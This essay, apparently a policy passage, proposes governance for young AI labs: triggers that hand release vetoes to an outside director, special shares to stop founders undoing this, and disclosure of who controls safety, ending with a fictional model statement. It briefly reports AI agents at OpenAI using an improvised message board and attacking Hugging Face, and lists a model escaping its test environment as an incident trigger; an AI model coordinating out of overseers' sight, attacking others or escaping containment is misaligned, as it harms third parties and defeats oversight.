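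The reviewer might cost $400,000 a year, Ruth $100,000 and the law firm $20,000, for a total of $520,000, or 2% of the lab's spending. Before the yearly review, the security engineer checks the testing records and the safety researchers check the security records. They swap because *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that staff who audit controls they recently helped design may not be independent.

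Maya can still wait 30 days and then release a dangerous model. That might be tolerable while the lab's models are weak, but not once a mistake could cause a catastrophe. The founders should therefore decide in advance when Ruth will be able to block a release instead of only delaying it.

### When should power pass?

A handover trigger should be easy to measure, and someone other than the founders should measure it. Any one of these would be enough:

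| Trigger | Illustrative level | What the outside director gains |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A planned model would pass 10²⁵ operations | Power to block training until the reviewer accepts the test plan |
| Capability | A model reaches any dangerous-skill threshold | Veto over its release |
| Deployment | 100,000 users, published weights, or agents working unsupervised inside the lab | Veto over that step |
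| Staff numbers | 40 people, including contractors | A full-time safety reviewer who reports to her, and a second outside director |
| Serious incident | Someone steals a model, or a model escapes its test environment | Control of the investigation and of any restart |
| A founder's departure | Maya or Ben leaves or stops working full-time | The right to fill that founder's board seat |

Computing power is the most useful early trigger because the lab knows it before training begins. The level here matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total should include the operations used to train any model that the lab builds on. If the lab downloads an open model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 10²³ of its own, it has done about 0.3% of the training but may have a model as dangerous as the original.

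A review trigger based on a model's capabilities measures danger more directly than one based on computing power, but a founder could avoid it by not testing. The simplest remedy is to treat an overdue test as a failed one. A founder could also plan a training run just below the computing limit, so the reviewer should see the company's computing bills.

The staff trigger is based on whether the lab has enough staff to spare a reviewer, rather than on how dangerous its models are. One full-time reviewer would be nearly 7% of the staff at a fifteen-person lab but 2.5% at a forty-person one. Unlike Anthropic's arrangement, the departure trigger prevents the remaining founder from inheriting the departing founder's power.

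Powers shouldn't return to the founders if the lab later shrinks or goes a year without an incident. The lab could also set a date, perhaps three years after its founding, when Ruth's veto begins even if nothing has triggered it. The founders might reasonably worry about a director who blocks everything, so they could ask for a clause that lets two outside reviewers overrule her if both state in writing that a model is safe.

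### How to stop founders from cancelling the handover

A trigger written only in the lab's safety framework gives little protection, because the founders can rewrite the framework. A clause in the company's charter is stronger, but a Delaware company can usually change its charter with the approval of its board and a majority of the votes. Maya and Ben control both, so they could delete the clause just before it took effect. Requiring 80% of the votes would force them to win over some investors, but those investors may want the release as much as Maya and Ben do.

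A better method is to create a special share with little or no claim on profits and give it to a charity or trust with no other stake in the lab. The charter can let the shareholder elect Ruth and her successors, and require that holder's consent for any change to her powers or to the triggers. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both choose directors through special shares. A small lab could use such a share to fill one board seat without giving up control of its budget or research.

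The founders could still get around it by adding three friendly directors to the board, merging the lab into a new company, or licensing its models to another business they own. The company should therefore need the holder's consent to merge, transfer important models, change the size of the board, or move to another state, where the law might treat the special share differently.

Investors can add a second safeguard by contract. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise its shareholders that it won't take certain steps without a named person's approval. An investor could also pay $60 million in two halves, with the second due only when the reviewer confirms that any triggered powers have passed to Ruth. The founders and the investor can normally change a contract between them whenever both agree, so it should require the special share's holder to approve any amendment.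 The founders should sign it before the money arrives, when they have most reason to agree and no particular release to defend.

All these terms depend on somebody enforcing them. The holder needs money set aside for a lawyer and enough warning to go to court before a release. METR's template has a committee approve any change to the safety policy at least two weeks before it takes effect. If the lab also had to notify the holder when the committee approved a change, the holder would have at least two weeks to ask a court to stop it.

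## What should a young AI company disclose about who controls safety?

Outsiders can rely on a safeguard only if they know about it. If a lab gives an outside director the power to delay releases but never announces it, the founders can take that power back without anyone outside noticing. Announcing it makes taking it back more embarrassing. A public statement of who controls safety also helps customers, job applicants and regulators judge a lab that has no such director yet.

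### Seven questions about control

A useful statement answers seven questions:

1. Who is responsible for safety, and what other jobs does that person have?
2. Who decides whether to release a model, inside the company as well as to the public?
3. Who can stop or overrule that decision, for how long, and who can dismiss them?
4. What do all these people stand to gain from a release? The company should give the founders' share of the votes as well as their share of the company, since supervoting shares can make the two very different.
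5. Which outsiders have reviewed the model or the company, what could they see, and who paid them?
6. What has nobody outside the company reviewed?
7. When will the arrangement change, and who could cancel the change?

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has 21 indicators, including whether a company makes clear who carries out its safety framework, whether separate people oversee them, and whether they are free from interference by, for example, the product team. None concerns votes or shareholdings, which matter a great deal in a company where two people can replace the board.

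Clear disclosure can show that a company's safety oversight is weak. The technology company G42 publishes the membership of its Frontier AI Governance Board, which consists of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. An executive committee approves changes to the framework. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 75% for reporting its governance structure, which seems fair. But readers can also see that the board isn't independent, because all four members hold company posts.

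The sixth question is the easiest to leave out. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information about 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. They wrote "None" when they could confirm that a safeguard didn't exist and "None found" when they had no information. If a lab doesn't mention outside testing, readers see only "None found" and can't tell whether the lab skipped the tests or kept them secret.

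### What should each audience receive?

Publishing everything would be a mistake, because a test result that helps an evaluator find a weakness could also help an attacker exploit it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to governments and other developers, while independent experts receive the key parts and advise both. A young lab can divide its information in a similar way:

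| Audience | What it should receive | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Answers to the seven questions, a summary of outside tests, and a log of changes | Decide whether to trust the company or use its model |
| Investors | The share register, voting agreements, handover terms, and safety problems that could delay a release | Insist on better terms before paying |
| Staff | The public answers, the reasons for each release decision, and the name of an outsider who hears complaints | Notice when the company doesn't do what it says |
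| Regulators and evaluators | Raw test results, training plans, security weaknesses and incident records | Test the company's claims |

Investors in a private lab have to ask for this information, because they can't rely on the filings that American securities law requires of listed companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with such filings. It had to leave out private companies, although OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's owner. Investors should therefore negotiate a contractual right to safety information. But they shouldn't see a dangerous test result before the outside director does, because they may profit from playing it down.

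Staff can check a company's public statements most easily. If the company says that two people approve every release, an engineer who knows that one of them was on holiday for the last release can spot a problem that no outsider could see.

### When should the company disclose it?

An annual report would come too late for many safety decisions. OpenAI's agents began using their improvised message board in May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two annual reports. A young lab changes even faster, so events should trigger its disclosures. The deadlines below are suggestions, and the law sometimes sets shorter ones for incidents.

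| Event | What to disclose | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| First large training run | The test plan and who can halt the run | Evaluator and staff before it starts. The public can learn who has the power to halt it without learning the model's size. |
| First internal use | What the model does, what it can access and who can shut it down | Staff and evaluator before it starts, and the public within a month |
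| First release | Who approved it, who reviewed it and what remains untested | Everyone, by the day of release |
| Serious incident | What happened and who decided to continue or restart the work | Outside director, evaluator and relevant authorities within 24 hours, and the public once the details no longer help attackers |
| Change of founder or policy | The old and new terms, who approved them and who gained votes | Staff and evaluator two weeks before a policy change, and the public when it takes effect. Everyone on the day a founder leaves. |

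A young AI company should also disclose how it uses its models internally, because a model can do harm before any customer has tried it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests giving the public only a broad summary, such as whether staff use the model to help write code or generate training data, which protects the company's working methods. The paper also recommends disclosing whether anyone has tried to break the safeguards, but warns that revealing details of the company's monitoring could create security problems. A small lab could tell the public that an outsider has tried to break its safeguards, and give the results only to its evaluator.

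A founder's departure needs its own announcement because votes may move with the founder, as they may have done at Thinking Machines.

### Do smaller developers disclose less?

The most detailed evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company got one point each time it disclosed enough about a subject, such as its training data or its policy on whistleblowers. The average score was 41. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

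Wan and colleagues report that established companies scored higher than start-ups, but their published scores don't clearly support this. The six companies they list as established and the seven they list as start-ups have almost equal average scores. Most of the discrepancy between the reported result and the scores disappears if xAI counts as a start-up. The study lists xAI as established because it now includes the social network X, but xAI was founded only in 2023.

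| How the averages are calculated | Established companies | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| As the study reports them | 46.4 | 35.6 |
| From the published scores and groups | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| With xAI as a start-up | 46.4 | 37.1 |
| With xAI as a start-up and without IBM | 34.3 | 37.1 |

Moving one company and removing another is enough to reverse the result, so the index provides no good evidence that start-ups disclose less.

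The comparison also doesn't separate companies by size, because the start-ups include OpenAI and Anthropic. The index left out any developer that hadn't released a model in 2025, so it couldn't have scored a lab like SSI. Two lesser-known start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, well above Google's 41. Both sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Wan and colleagues observe that smaller companies tend to be more willing to explain how they build their models, while the largest ones put more resources into writing policies.

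Only a few of the 100 indicators concern control. Companies meet one by disclosing a chart of the staff who develop and release the model, which only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs did. Another is whether some body reviews important issues before release, but an internal body counts, so a company could earn the point with a committee that answers to the founder. No indicator covers founders' votes, their financial interests or the power to dismiss the chief executive, so a company could score 100 even if its founder controlled everything.

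*The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives a bleaker picture of safety disclosure. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety fields for each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 fields. They found nothing about outside testing for 23 agents. Large AI companies generally reported the most. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

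The index wasn't designed to show whether smaller developers disclose less, although this result seems to suggest they do. It included only agents that had attracted a great deal of public interest, or whose developers were worth at least $1 billion or belonged to a recognised industry group. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller developers may behave differently. Moonshot is also Chinese, and most of the Chinese developers in the index published no safety framework, so its low score may have more to do with its country than its size.

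Among ordinary companies, smaller ones seem to say less about risk. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) examined British annual reports and found that companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, often mentioned AI without naming any risk from it. The study suggests that AIM's lighter rules and the companies' size and resources are likely reasons. But most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so their reports are only weak evidence of how AI labs behave.

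A company's choices seem to matter more than its age. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Part of the gap arose because companies used their reports to disclose information they had never published, and part probably arose because secretive companies declined to participate. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

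### Would disclosure reveal research plans?

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Google told Wan and colleagues that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic similarly called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators.

But these reasons don't apply to the name of the person who approves a release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI labs publish a map of who holds which powers and a register of important decisions. It argues that publishing these would show competitors how a lab is governed, but not what its models can do.

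That is true of the map but not always of the register. Competitors could estimate a new model's size and release date from an entry recording that the founders approved a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 4 May. The lab can give such an entry to its evaluator immediately and publish it when the model comes out. If the lab abandons the model, it can publish the entry a year later.

### Does it take too much staff time?

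One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to write a report. This is a reasonable excuse for a small lab, since companies have about four weeks to provide 100 detailed answers.

Answering seven questions takes much less work. If a founder and an operations manager together spend ten hours on the first version and two hours on each of five updates in the same year, the statement takes 20 hours. Fifteen employees who each work 1,800 hours a year work 27,000 hours, so the statement takes less than 0.1% of the lab's time. Getting legal advice and preparing evidence for an evaluator would add to the work, though the lab needs that evidence for any outside review.

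The first version of the disclosure may take much longer to write if the founders discover that they disagree about who can stop a release. That time is well spent, because they would otherwise have the same argument on the day a model failed a test.

### Does it reward good writing instead of safe conduct?

This objection is harder to answer. The transparency index gave companies sample answers, and IBM, the top scorer, copied their format in almost every answer. IBM may fully deserve its score, and a common format makes companies easier to compare, but the copying shows that a company can learn to write what graders want.

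Companies can also choose which results to publish. Staufer and colleagues found test scores for the abilities of nine agents, but often no safety results for them. They see this as a mild form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes general principles but only some of the evidence needed to judge the risk. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, cautions that a company may acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it.

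Outside confirmation helps because readers no longer have to take the company's word. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* distinguishes between expert reviews, which assess whether a framework would work, and audits, which check whether the company follows it. A statement about who controls safety also allows a simpler check. A lawyer can compare it with the company's charter, share register and contracts, then publish a signed note listing the accurate sentences. This might take a day or two at a small lab. Even a short visit can expose a false impression. Anyone who asked to meet OceanGate's director of safety would have learned that nobody clearly held the post.

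A dated change log also makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. Each entry should give the old wording, the new wording, the date and the person who approved the change. When xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation, the public didn't find out for about 15 months. Wan and colleagues still had OpenAI's answers from the year before, so they could tell that it had stopped naming its supplier of computing power.

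Founders could rewrite the log too, so the lab should send every version to an outsider or a public web archive on the day it appears. Readers can also use the log to spot unkept promises, such as a company saying in six versions over three years that it will "soon" appoint an independent director.

Neither method shows that the company is safe. A company might state that one founder decides everything, and a lawyer might confirm that this is true. But customers and regulators would then know that the arrangement is weak, and could ask for a better one.

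### A model statement

Quillmere AI is a fictional company with 18 staff and no independent overseer. Its full public statement, about 160 words, is in the left-hand column.

| Quillmere's statement | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| Quillmere has no independent overseer. Nobody outside the company can delay or stop a release. | A lawyer can check the charter and contracts. The company has little reason to invent this. |
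| Nadia Orr, co-founder and chief executive, is responsible for safety and makes every release decision. | The public can check her job. Staff or an evaluator can check who really decides. |
| She and co-founder Tomas Lind own 45% of the company and hold 68% of the votes and two of three board seats. An investor holds the third. | A lawyer can check the share register and charter. |
| All three directors could profit from a release. | A lawyer can check their shareholdings. |
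| Any employee can pause a training run, but Orr can restart it. | Staff can check, especially once somebody has tried it. |
| In November 2026 we paid Harrow Testing to examine our current model for hacking skills. Harrow has published its full report. | Anyone can read the report on Harrow's own website. |
| No outsider has tested the model for biological risks or reviewed our internal use of it. | This is hard to prove, but it is an unflattering admission. |
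| By 1 June 2027, or before training any model with more than 10²⁵ operations if sooner, we will appoint an outside director who can delay releases. | Anyone can check the date. Only someone who sees the computing bills can check the training limit. |
| Last changed: 1 December 2026. Our change log contains all earlier versions. | Anyone can compare the log with archived copies. |

Quillmere's least flattering statements need the least checking, because the company gains little by falsely admitting that nobody can stop its founders. Its promise of an outside director deserves the most suspicion, because it makes the company look better today without requiring it to do anything until June. Readers should also ask then who chose the director and who can dismiss them.
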